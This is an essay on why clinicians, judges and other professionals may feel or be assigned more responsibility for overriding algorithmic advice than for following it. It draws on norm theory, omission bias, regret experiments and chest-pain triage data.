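# Why Overriding an Algorithm Feels More Responsible Than Following It

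## The choice to follow or override algorithmic advice

Algorithmic advice is the output of a program or scoring rule that a professional sees before making a decision but is free to reject. A judge setting bail may see a defendant's predicted risk of missing court, a loan officer may see an applicant's predicted chance of default, and an emergency doctor may see a patient's cardiac score. Professionals follow the advice when they decide as the algorithm recommends and override it when they decide otherwise. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) places these settings in the middle of a spectrum, between decisions people make without an algorithm and decisions dictated by an algorithm's rule.

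When a decision turns out badly, having overridden an algorithm may weigh more heavily on the person responsible than having followed it. Albright quotes a school therapist on releasing a person whom software has rated high risk: "and you're just going to let them go?" The same release would look like an ordinary misjudgment if there were no warning on file. This matters because much regulation now relies on people's willingness to override algorithms. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems in fields such as health care and law enforcement. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that this means having people detect and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Overseers cannot do this if they are unwilling to risk the consequences of disagreeing with the algorithm.

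### A patient with chest pain

A man in his fifties comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor takes his history, records an electrocardiogram and tests his blood for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A decision tool combines the results and recommends admission. The doctor has also noticed that the pain sharpens when she presses on his ribs, which suggests a strained muscle, but the tool has no field for this finding. She must decide whether to follow the recommendation and admit him or override it and send him home.

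Emergency departments often face this choice. Chest pain accounts for about 7.8 million emergency visits a year in the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cost Savings from Emergency Department Chest Pain Patient Evaluation*. Hsieh, Chu and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* that under 10% of suspected cardiac cases prove to be acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart.

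The widely used HEART score gives 0 to 2 points each for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin. It identifies about 96% of patients who go on to have a major cardiac event, but correctly clears only about 50% of those who do not. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will have such an event, the score would flag 96 of the 100 and 450 of the other 900. If a hospital treated every flag as advice to admit, 450 of the 546 recommendations would be for patients who would not have an event. Newer models can be more selective. In *First-line risk stratification with machine learning models facilitates rapid triage*, 78.1% of the patients above the model's upper cut-off had the type of heart attack it predicts, but more than a fifth did not.

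Here, whether a recommendation is "right" or "wrong" depends on what was actually the matter with the man. A recommendation can be wrong in this sense and still have been sensible when the tool issued it.

### Who bears the harm, and who finds out

| | Tool right: he has a dangerous heart condition | Tool wrong: he has a strained muscle |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows and admits him** | He gets treatment. The chart shows a diagnosis that bears out the admission. There is no error to discover. | He bears needless tests, radiation and perhaps a bill, and other patients wait for the bed. The chart shows normal results. Staff can see that he was well but seldom count the stay as an error. |
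| **She overrides and discharges him** | He may have a heart attack at home. The chart shows the recommendation, the discharge and any reason she wrote down. Discovery is likely if he comes back, complains or dies, less so if he goes to another hospital. | He sleeps at home. The chart shows an override and nothing after it. She will probably never learn that she was right. |

The entries on discovery reflect how little emergency doctors hear about their patients afterwards. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* (Strauss, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) found no systematic way for doctors to get this news. Of the 24 physicians surveyed, 20 looked up charts by hand, and the news they received without asking was mostly bad. One said, "I get feedback if someone complains or dies." Doctors also telephoned patients they were worried about. A patient discharged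 against the algorithm's advice is a likely candidate for such a call, so doctors' own follow-up may disproportionately turn up failed overrides.

Bail decisions show the same pattern more starkly. If a released defendant commits a crime, the release is visibly a mistake. But as Albright points out, nobody can check whether a detention was necessary, because the detained defendant had no chance to commit a crime. The paperwork was also uneven, since Kentucky judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the state's bail recommendation, though two words such as "flight risk" were enough.

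The risk of missing a heart attack comes from discharging the patient, not from overriding the tool. The two can be confused in the chest-pain case because the tool happens to recommend the cautious option, admission. If it recommended discharge instead, a doctor who followed it could miss a heart attack, while one who overrode it would risk only a needless admission.

Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, studied this reversed version in 33,392 patients with low HEART scores at six emergency departments. Doctors admitted 2,101 of them (6.3%). Within 30 days, 40 of the admitted patients (1.90%) had died, had a heart attack or undergone a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 80 of the 31,291 sent home (0.26%). The doctors who overrode the score had evidently detected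 some real risk, although 29 of the 40 events were procedures, which become more likely once a patient is in hospital for tests. Yet two thirds of all the bad outcomes were among patients whose doctors had followed the score. The true number may be higher, because the records could miss discharged patients who fell ill or died elsewhere.

### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, such as a 3% chance of a major cardiac event within 30 days, while a recommendation is a proposed action. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a judgment, which data cannot supply, about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

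*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) shows how to calculate the risk above which a hospital should admit a patient. Let *c*₁ be the loss from admitting a patient who is well and *c*₂ the loss from discharging one who is ill. If *p* is the chance that he is ill, discharge has an expected loss of *p* × *c*₂ and admission an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *c*₁. Admission is better when *p* is above *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂), the point at which the two are equal. A hospital that regards a missed case as 49 times as bad as a needless admission should therefore admit at any risk above 2%, while one that sets the ratio at 19 should admit above 5%. The two hospitals would get opposite recommendations for a patient with a 3% risk of a heart problem, even though they agree on his risk.

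A similar dispute exists over the HEART score. The pathway in *Implementation and impact analysis of a transitional care pathway for patients* made patients with a score of 3 or less eligible for early discharge and recommended cardiology consultation or admission for those with a score of 4 or more. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score* cites studies in which doctors missed a major event in up to 3.3% of patients scoring 3, above the 2% generally accepted in the field. Lowering the cut-off by one point would reverse the advice for every patient scoring 3 without changing any score.

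In 2011, Kentucky's legislature passed a law recommending release without money bail for every defendant who scored below 14 out of 24 on the state's bail tool. That covered 90% of cases, while judges were granting such release in 32%. Albright calculates that a threshold of 4 would have matched existing practice. The legislature set it higher because it wanted more people released.

McLaughlin and Spiess note that a doctor may read a high risk score as an instruction to test, even if nobody wrote one. People given only a number can therefore feel some of the pressure of a recommendation.

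### Regret, responsibility and liability

Suppose the doctor discharges the man against the tool's recommendation and he has a heart attack that night. Regret is her wish that she had chosen differently. Felt responsibility is how far she sees the heart attack as her own doing, and attributed responsibility is how far others, such as his family, her colleagues or a jury, hold her answerable for it. Legal liability is narrower than any of these. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), a patient who sues for malpractice in either the United States or Germany must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that she failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the injury.

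Regret, self-blame, blame from others and legal liability do not always occur together. A clinician whose patient is harmed after discharge may bitterly regret the decision without thinking it her fault, if she examined him thoroughly and her colleagues would have done the same. His family may blame her entirely while a court finds that she met the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful practitioner would do in the same circumstances. If she had been careless but he had come to no harm, she would owe no damages, because there would be no injury to sue over. And if an algorithm had recommended discharge, she might feel only half responsible for the decision while his family held her fully responsible.

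That last gap seems plausible given what clinicians and the public tell researchers. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026), ten of the 11 cardiologists interviewed thought the clinician should stay fully responsible when using such a tool. One of the ten made an exception for strict rules tied to a score, which would put the doctor in "a straitjacket". Some cancer doctors in *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* worried that their successors would feel less responsible for decisions made with AI. The public may not share that feeling. Surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy* found that people mostly hold physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often hold developers and institutions responsible.

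Experiments also show that one of these reactions can change while another does not, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the others. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing an automated system felt less responsible for a crash when a support system had left them only one available action, but they did not hold the AI or the developer correspondingly more responsible. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers shifted slightly more responsibility from a decision-maker to the adviser when the adviser was a person than when it was an AI, but they did not punish the decision-maker any less.

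### Why a doctor might follow

Following the algorithm is often the right choice. In a hypothetical example from an In-Mind article, a tool diagnoses 90% of cases accurately and doctors manage 80%. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and their mistakes are independent, doctor and tool will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the tool will be right in 18 of them. A doctor who knows nothing further about a case should defer to the tool. She adds value by recognizing some of the other eight, perhaps from a clue such as pain when she presses the ribs.

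People can follow algorithmic advice for poor reasons. Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice from any cause, including inattention and misplaced trust. For example, a doctor sees "admit" on the screen and admits a patient with chest pain without examining his ribs. Compliance bias is following a recommendation more often than the information in it justifies, because departing from it exposes the person deciding to extra personal consequences. A doctor with this bias examines the patient and concludes that he would be better off at home, but admits him anyway because she would be in more trouble if he had a heart attack after she overrode the algorithm.

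The chart looks the same whether a doctor followed the tool because of compliance bias, without examining the patient, or with good reason to trust it, so a high rate of following cannot by itself establish compliance bias. The better test keeps the information the same and changes the consequences of an override for the doctor. If nobody could ever find out what the tool had recommended, a doctor with compliance bias should override more. A doctor who never examined the patient, or who had good reason to trust the tool, would behave as before.

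### The claim to be tested

The claim is that people feel, and are assigned, more responsibility when they override an algorithm than when they follow it, given the same outcome and care. McLaughlin and Spiess include a version of this in their model. A doctor who misses a heart attack incurs a penalty of *c*₂ if the tool recommended discharge, and *c*₂ plus an extra amount if it recommended admission. The penalty for a needless admission is likewise larger if the tool recommended discharge. They call such preferences recommendation-dependent and trace them to audits, backlash and the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains. They assume the extra penalty, so evidence is needed to establish whether it exists and how much of it reflects responsibility.

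To hold the outcome equal, we can compare two doctors who each discharge a patient, where both patients have the same heart attack but one doctor's tool recommended admission and the other's recommended discharge. Holding care equal is harder, because a recommendation to admit is itself a sign of danger, so the doctor who overrode it had more warning. Blaming the overriding doctor more may be quite reasonable unless the rest of her evidence was more reassuring than the other doctor's.

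Tacconelli and colleagues nearly make the right comparison, using a design first run on American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. Rejecting advice to give the standard dose lowered the ratings, while accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice received about equal ratings. But a physician who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, so the comparison does not separate the effect of overriding the AI from the effect of departing from the standard dose.

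Comparing physicians who gave the same dose separates the effect of overriding the AI from the effect of the dose. Americans rated the reasonableness of physicians who gave the standard dose at 5.45 if they had followed the AI and 5.03 if they had overridden it. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The penalty for overriding was 0.42 points at both doses, which is modest but fits the claim. The German results were weaker but in the same direction. The difference was statistically clear for only one of the two doses among physicians, and only for the other among laypeople. Reasonableness is close to attributed responsibility, but these ratings are little evidence of what the physician would feel.

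Several findings would count against the claim that overriding an algorithm in itself draws more blame than following it. People might blame the doctor who followed the algorithm as much or more, perhaps because they despise her for letting a machine think for her. The penalty for overriding might disappear if both doctors had equally strong evidence, which would mean people were reacting to ignored warnings. Or it might appear only when the advice matched ordinary practice, in which case people would be reacting to the break with custom rather than to the algorithm. Norm theory would predict something like this, since it holds that an event provokes a stronger reaction when a more normal alternative comes easily to mind. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, would matter only if people see following as the more passive choice.

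Some evidence suggests that people worry about following and overriding to a similar degree. In *Community Health Nurses' Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada* (Henderson Betkus, Banner and colleagues, 2026), 77.7% of surveyed nurses were concerned about their accountability if they accepted a wrong recommendation, and 73.8% if they dismissed a correct one. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) also feared both errors. One imagined a tool flagging a suicide risk that they had discounted; another thought that a death after trusting the machine would be "still the psychiatrist's fault". *Augmentation or erosion?* describes possible legal liability both for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice. The nurses' and physicians' answers don't show which mistake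 would trouble people more after the same injury, so they count against the simple view that following feels safe, but only weakly against the claim that overriding feels more responsible.

Frequent overriding would not refute the claim that professionals are penalized more for an override that goes wrong than for following advice that turns out to be wrong. They may override often despite the greater penalty because of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use or follow an algorithm that performs at least as well as the alternative.

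## Why departing from the normal course increases regret

If the man with chest pain has a heart attack after the doctor overrides the tool, she will probably think, "If only I had admitted him." She could also wish that he had gone to a different hospital or that the blood test had been more sensitive, but those thoughts come less easily. Norm theory is one explanation of which alternatives come to mind after a bad outcome and why they affect how strongly people feel about it.

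Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue in *Norm Theory* that people judge an event largely against alternatives they think of afterwards, not only against what they expected beforehand. In one example, two travellers share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their separate flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Of 138 respondents, 96% thought the second man would be more upset. Both men had expected to miss their flights and both did, so their expectations cannot explain the difference. The second man can more easily imagine having caught his plane because he missed it by only five minutes.

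When people imagine a different outcome, they find unusual facts the easiest to change. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky tested this in 1982 with a story about a Mr. Jones, who died when a truck ran a red light and hit his car. In one version he had left work early and driven his usual route. In the other he had left at his usual time but taken the shore road for the view. Participants wrote down how his family might complete the thought "if only". More than 80% of the answers that mentioned the time or the route changed whichever was unusual back to normal.

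People react more strongly to an outcome when they can easily imagine it having gone differently. Kahneman and Miller call this emotional amplification. They described two drivers who have similar accidents, one on his regular way home and the other on a road he takes only for a change of scenery. Of 92 respondents, 82% expected the second driver to be more upset. In another experiment described in *Norm Theory*, people recommended over $100,000 more in compensation for a man injured in a shop robbery if he had gone to that shop only because his regular one was closed. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two preregistered studies, with 684 participants, that replicated the effect of unusual behavior on regret.

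### Regret after acting and after doing nothing

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example involves two investors. Paul thinks about moving his money from company A to company B but leaves it where it is. George moves his from B to A. Each then finds out that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had done the opposite. Of 138 respondents, 92% thought George would feel more regret and 8% chose Paul. According to norm theory, this is because George can easily imagine having left his shares alone, while Paul has to imagine doing something he never did. People regret a bad outcome more when it follows from something they did than from doing nothing, which psychologists call the action effect. It resembles omission bias but concerns regret rather than moral judgment.

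If George feels worse than Paul because leaving shares alone is normal, the difference should shrink where trading is normal. Feldman and Albarracín (2017), in *Norm theory and the action-effect*, tested this in four experiments with 675 Americans. In the first, Paul and George worked for an investment firm. When the firm preferred caution, 88% of participants expected George to feel more regret, compared with 72% when they read nothing about its preferences and 56% when it favored action. In the second, the norm came from coworkers' behavior, and the corresponding figures were 87%, 71% and 48%.

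In the third experiment, participants imagined making the investment themselves. In a society that valued inaction, they expected to regret switching far more than staying put (5.46 against 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 6). In a society that valued action, they expected to regret switching slightly less (4.16 against 4.89). In the fourth experiment, the norms were a family's, and the two men's decisions were secret, so relatives could not punish either of them for departing from the norm. Participants still expected George to feel less regret, relative to Paul, when the family valued action, so fear of disapproval cannot be the whole explanation.

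Feldman and Albarracín overstate the second and third results by calling them reversals of the action effect. A figure of 48% is almost an even split, and the gap in the active society could easily be chance (p = 0.098). The norms removed the extra regret for acting without clearly creating extra regret for doing nothing. By contrast, earlier vaccination studies that Feldman and Albarracín review found that changing what was normal did not affect people's bias towards inaction.

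A clearer reversal occurs when earlier results give a reason to act. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, told Dutch students about two soccer coaches. One fields three new players, the other keeps his team as it is, and both lose 3–0. When the students knew nothing about the previous match, 78% expected more regret from the coach who made changes. The share rose to 91% when both teams had won the previous match, and fell to 31% when both had lost it.

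These percentages measure how many people expect a difference in regret, but not how large a difference they expect. In one of the experiments, 75 students also rated each coach's regret from 1 to 7. Among those who knew nothing about the previous match, 76% thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret, yet the average ratings were fairly close, at 4.9 for him and 4.0 for the other coach. After an earlier loss, the gap was wider and the coach who made changes was rated as less regretful, at 2.9 compared with 4.8 for the other coach.

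The students' ratings of responsibility followed a similar pattern. After an earlier loss, they rated the coach who had done nothing as more responsible for the new defeat (5.2) than the coach who had acted (3.2). Once Zeelenberg and colleagues accounted for responsibility, the earlier result no longer predicted regret. This suggests that people regret failing to act when action is called for because they feel responsible for what follows, although regret could also have influenced the responsibility ratings.

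Feldman and Albarracín, by contrast, found that coworker norms changed whom participants expected to feel more regret, but not whom they held responsible (George in 77% of answers). One possible reason is that a coach can take a defeat as evidence that his team needs changing, whereas a trader learns from his firm's culture only what his colleagues value. An algorithm's recommendation is more like the defeat because it contains information about the case, so overriding it may increase felt responsibility as well as regret.

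### When the algorithm, custom and habit disagree

Whether a decision counts as normal depends on what it is compared with. Feldman (2019), in *What is normal?*, distinguishes what a person usually does, what the situation or role calls for, and what the surrounding society or workplace favors. In four experiments with 1,237 participants, each changed expected regret by a broadly similar amount (0.65 standard deviations for past behavior, 0.59 for expectations and 0.75 for social norms), and the effects were mostly additive.

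Departing from one's own habits can increase regret but reduce blame. Kahneman and Miller described two drivers who each pick up a hitchhiker and get robbed. Mr. Jones almost never gives lifts, while Mr. Smith often does. Most respondents (88%) expected Jones to feel more regret, but 77% thought other people would criticize Smith more. By the same logic, a doctor who rarely overrides the tool might regret a failed override more than one who overrides it every week, while colleagues might criticize the frequent overrider more.

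In the chest-pain case, the doctor's own record with similar patients is her past behavior, her department's custom is a social norm, and the tool's recommendation is closest to a situational expectation. Let *t*, *c* and *h* be the extra regret she feels when a decision goes wrong after departing from the tool, custom or her own habit, respectively. If she overrides the tool, she also departs from any other norm that agrees with it, whereas if she follows it, she departs only from those that disagree. For equally bad outcomes, overriding therefore adds *t* ± *c* ± *h* to the regret she would feel from following, with a plus sign for each norm that agrees with the tool and a minus sign for each that disagrees.

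Feldman's last experiment, with 403 participants, offers a rough check. It again involved two soccer coaches and varied all three kinds of norm. The result of the previous match can stand in for the tool's recommendation, since a coach is expected to make changes after a loss and keep the team after a win. The last column of the table rearranges Feldman's averages so that 6 means definitely more regret for the coach who went against that expectation, 1 means definitely more for the coach who followed it, and 3.5 is neutral.

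| Custom | Her own habit | Extra regret from overriding | Average for the coaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the tool | Agrees with the tool | *t* + *c* + *h* | 4.9 |
| Agrees with the tool | Disagrees | *t* + *c* − *h* | 3.6 |
| Disagrees | Agrees with the tool | *t* − *c* + *h* | 3.8 |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | *t* − *c* − *h* | 2.8 |

The doctor should regret wrongly overriding the tool much more than wrongly following it when custom and her own habit both support the tool. If only one of them does, the difference should be small. If neither does, she should regret wrongly following the tool more, unless its recommendation matters to her as much as custom and habit combined. A newly qualified doctor may have no habit to depart from. If her department's custom contradicts the tool and matters to her about as much as the tool's recommendation, she should regret the two mistakes about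 equally.

All this assumes equally bad outcomes, as when both coaches lose 3–0. But a heart attack at home is much worse than a night of needless tests, so the chest-pain doctor would probably regret the heart attack more, whichever decision was normal. The fairer comparison is again between two doctors who make the same decision after opposite recommendations. If custom and habit are the same for both, *c* and *h* cancel out and the difference is *t*. The American ratings of physicians' reasonableness fit this pattern, since the penalty for overriding the AI was the same at both doses, although reasonableness is not the same as regret.

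The size of *t* probably depends on how much the recommendation reveals about the patient. Zeelenberg and colleagues found that an earlier defeat mattered less when it revealed little about the team. When two amateur teams had lost to other amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected more regret from the coach who then made no changes. When the teams had lost to professionals, only 27 of 50 expected this, because losing to a much stronger side is little reason to change the team. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a flag from the HEART score raises a patient's risk from 10% to only about 18%. A doctor who knows this may see the flag as little reason to change her decision, like the coach whose team lost to professionals. She would have more reason to regret overriding a model that is right about nearly four in five of the patients it flags.

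### Choosing between an AI and a person

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, brought AI into this kind of experiment. They asked 245 UK residents to imagine being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis, with help available from a senior analyst or an AI tool such as ChatGPT. Each participant read one of eight versions of the scenario, which varied in whether others at the firm usually consulted the analyst or the AI, whether those others were colleagues or the boss, and whether the new employee did the same. In every version, the client disliked the analysis. Participants then rated their regret on five items, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 5.

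Going against the norm raised regret by 0.25 points on average, while using the AI rather than the analyst raised it by 0.89. Whether the norm came from colleagues or the boss made no clear difference. Using the AI added 1.14 points of regret when the analyst was the norm and about 0.62 when AI was the norm, so a norm of using AI roughly halved the extra regret.

The average effect of going against the norm came mostly from participants who used AI. Those who used AI where others asked the analyst had an average regret of 4.32, compared with 3.91 for those who used AI where it was the norm. The version closest to overriding an algorithm is the one where the employee asks the analyst although everyone else uses AI. Average regret in that version was 3.25, almost the same as when asking the analyst was the norm (3.19) and lower than when the employee followed the AI norm (3.91).

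One reason may be that a person is easier to blame. Blaming the expert was a recurring theme when participants who had chosen the analyst against an AI norm explained their feelings. A doctor who overrides a tool on her own judgment has no analyst to blame. The setting may also matter. Kornowicz and colleagues adapted their design from experiments by Jonathan Bogard and Suzanne Shu, some of them about medicine. In those experiments, going against the norm had a larger effect than using an algorithm, and people even preferred the algorithm when it was the norm. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that regret may be greater in medicine because the stakes are higher.

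Neither result shows what happens when a professional overrides a tool already in place. The consulting employee decides whom to ask, whereas the doctor has seen the tool's recommendation and decides whether to accept it. The norm for consulting a tool can also differ from the norm for following it. If a department expects its doctors to consult the tool for every patient but they reject its advice half the time, overriding it is normal.

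The employee also never learns what the other adviser would have said. Kornowicz and colleagues follow regret theory in defining regret as what people feel on learning that another option would have turned out better, but their scenario leaves open whether it would have. A few participants said they could not know whether the AI would have done any better. After the heart attack, the doctor does know what the advice was, because the recommendation to admit him is in the chart. If norm theory is right, seeing the better alternative should increase her regret, but the consulting scenario could not test this.

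## Whether following a recommendation is an action or an omission

Omission bias may also explain why overriding an algorithm might draw more blame, provided that people see following it as a failure to act. But a doctor has to write a prescription to follow a recommendation to prescribe a drug, and can override that recommendation by doing nothing. So we have to establish when following is the passive choice before we can use omission bias as an explanation.

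### The evidence for omission bias

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students about John, a club tennis player about to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when Lendl orders it unprompted. Lendl falls ill and John wins in both endings, but 65% of the students thought John's silence was less immoral than his recommendation. In a second story, a witness either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and 68% thought keeping quiet was less immoral. Only one student thought the omission was worse, and only in one of the stories.

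People might assume that someone who acts has worse intentions than someone who stays silent. In a follow-up with 36 participants, John is about to recommend the dressing. In one ending he does, and in the other Lendl orders it before John says anything. Of the 33 participants who thought John's intentions were the same in both endings, 10 still judged the recommendation worse and none judged the silence worse. Some participants therefore showed the bias even when they saw no difference in intention, but most did not.

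These participants compared the endings side by side. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) reran the first experiment with 313 Americans, who each read only one ending of each story. Participants still rated the harmful acts as moderately more immoral than the omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. They also attributed moderately more responsibility to the person who acted, by 0.53 and 0.40, although the researchers measured this by how much compensation participants would award.

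Participants expected slightly more regret from people who had kept silent than from those who had acted, whereas the investor George was expected to regret acting. This may be because someone like John, who talks his rival into eating something harmful, seems unlikely to be sorry. Participants who saw more intent to harm also expected less regret. A doctor who makes an honest mistake is not much like John, so these stories give only a rough idea of how large the effect would be for her.

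In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most corrections. It was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, so omission bias may predict how others will judge a doctor better than it predicts what she will do.

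Spranca and colleagues did find some preference for doing nothing in medical decisions. They asked 48 people to imagine an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment that removed this risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Another version swapped the percentages. Participants rated each option from −100 to 100 as a physician, as the patient and as a public health official. Averaged over both versions, those imagining themselves as the physician rated doing nothing 11 points higher than treating. Across the three roles, participants rarely preferred the riskier option, but they did so in 13% of comparisons when it meant doing nothing and in 2% when it meant treating. One participant wrote that if they treated the patient, "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

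Doing nothing usually keeps things as they are, so these results might reflect a preference for the status quo. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe their earlier experiments separating inaction from the status quo. When people had to act to keep the status quo, they preferred to let it change. When both options required action, they had no preference for the status quo, and when both options led to something new, they still preferred the one that required no action. Later experiments did find some preference for the status quo itself. But the earlier results suggest that if a hospital's software will change a patient's treatment unless somebody stops it, omission bias favors letting the change happen.

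### What makes a choice feel like an omission

Moving one's body is only part of what people mean by acting. Spranca and colleagues described a soldier who wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one ending he leaves an antenna pointing the wrong way, and in another he happens to be blocking the antenna and stays where he is. He does nothing in either, but 14 of 27 participants thought blocking the antenna was worse.

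The same number of participants thought it worse for the soldier to turn the antenna the wrong way than to step away from a badly aimed antenna that worked only while he stood beside it, although he moves in both endings. In each pair of endings, participants were more lenient when the message would not have arrived even if the soldier had never been there.

A visible second cause can also reduce blame. Nine of the 27 participants thought it worse to push a neighbor's car downhill than to move a rock out of the path of a car with faulty brakes. When Spranca and colleagues repeated the scenarios and gave participants a list of possible reasons, a second cause on its own made a difference to only four of 20, which could easily be chance. The only factor that clearly mattered by itself was what would have happened in the person's absence.

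This suggests a test for algorithmic advice: if the doctor had done nothing at all, would the patient have received what the algorithm recommended?

### Three ways of giving a professional the last word

Whether following a recommendation is an action or an omission depends on how the hospital has set up the tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "on the loop", who monitors a system and intervenes in exceptional cases, from one "in the loop", who approves each decision. When a person is on the loop, the system acts unless they veto it. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that will kill a man unless its driver overrides it. A person in the loop may have to confirm the system's proposal, or may see the proposal and then enter a decision from scratch.

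Suppose a tool advises a doctor on whether to give a blood thinner to a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The drug lowers the patient's risk of a stroke but raises the risk of serious bleeding.

| Arrangement | Advice | To follow, she | To override, she | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts unless vetoed | Treat | Lets the order go through | Cancels the order | He gets the drug, as recommended |
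| The system acts unless vetoed | Do not treat | Lets the system close the case | Orders the drug | He gets no drug, as recommended |
| She must confirm | Treat | Confirms the order | Rejects it or leaves it unconfirmed | He gets no drug, against the recommendation |
| She must confirm | Do not treat | Confirms that he needs no drug | Rejects the advice and orders the drug | He gets no drug, as recommended |
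| She enters a decision from scratch | Treat | Writes a prescription | Writes nothing | He gets no drug, against the recommendation |
| She enters a decision from scratch | Do not treat | Writes nothing | Writes a prescription | He gets no drug, as recommended |

In four of the six rows, a doctor who does nothing has in effect followed the advice. In the other two, the tool recommends treatment but cannot start it, so doing nothing overrides the advice. If her patient then has a stroke, omission bias should make people judge her less harshly than a doctor who prescribed the drug as recommended and whose patient had an equally serious bleed. Software can change this by requiring a written reason for rejecting the order, because overriding then takes some work too.

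The doctor treating the man with chest pain fits neither pattern. If she does nothing, he stays in the emergency department, neither admitted nor sent home. She has to give an order whether she follows the tool or overrides it, so neither choice is an omission in the ordinary sense.

The table also allows a fairer comparison, between two doctors who make the same decision after opposite recommendations. Suppose neither patient gets the drug and both have a stroke. If the system acts unless vetoed, the doctor who followed it did nothing, while the one who overrode it had to cancel an order, so omission bias predicts more blame for overriding. It predicts the same if both patients get the drug and bleed, because the doctor who followed let an order through and the one who overrode placed the order herself. If doctors write their own prescriptions, either both wrote one or neither did, so omission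 bias predicts no difference in blame. It also predicts no difference where doctors must confirm the system's orders, unless people see confirming an order as less of an act than writing one.

The Americans who rated physicians' chemotherapy decisions gave lower ratings to those who overrode a recommendation than to those who followed one, even when both had actively given the same dose. This is a problem for omission bias as a general explanation. Either participants saw giving a recommended dose as somehow more passive, or something other than omission bias lowered the ratings.

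### Advice to treat and advice to hold back

Omission bias also implies that doctors who enter their own decisions should find it easier to override advice to treat, since they need only refrain, than to override advice against treatment. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*.

Ryan and colleagues gave 420 American primary care physicians a written case about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or ADHD. The physicians first judged whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or for a formal ADHD assessment. They then read about an AI tool, saw its randomly assigned recommendation and made a final decision. Of the physicians who were initially against treatment or referral, 66.7% changed their minds when the AI recommended it, while only 21.6% of those initially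 in favor changed theirs when the AI advised against it. The researchers suggest that physicians may feel more exposed to liability if they decline to do something that an AI has explicitly recommended.

The gap between 66.7% and 21.6% exaggerates how much the direction of the advice mattered, because some physicians drifted towards treatment anyway. When the AI agreed with physicians who were against treating, 18.2% of them still ended up treating. When it agreed with those in favor, only 4.5% switched. Relative to these rates, contrary advice raised switching by 48 percentage points among physicians initially against treatment and 17 among those in favor. It multiplied the odds of switching by about nine in the first group and about six in the second, with widely overlapping margins of error. Some of the drift may come from the change of question, since the first used a five-point scale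 and the last a yes or no.

The AI's advice to treat also came with a higher-certainty result than its advice not to treat, so the physicians may have deferred to certainty more than to a call for action. In addition, they had less reason to avoid acting because a referral or a common prescription carries little immediate risk. The experiment does not establish that advice to treat is especially persuasive, but the physicians showed no sign of welcoming the chance to do nothing.

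A patient who comes to a doctor with symptoms may create an expectation that the doctor will act. Spranca and colleagues thought people might prefer action in such situations, and Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, acknowledge evidence that an action bias sometimes exists. If doctors feel pressure to act, a recommendation to treat would add to it.

### The duty to decide

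A passer-by who fails to help a stranger can say that helping was not his job, but a doctor has a duty to decide about her patient's treatment. Not prescribing a drug is therefore a clinical decision, and so is letting a system's order go through when she was supposed to check it. On this view, she cannot excuse either one by calling it an omission.

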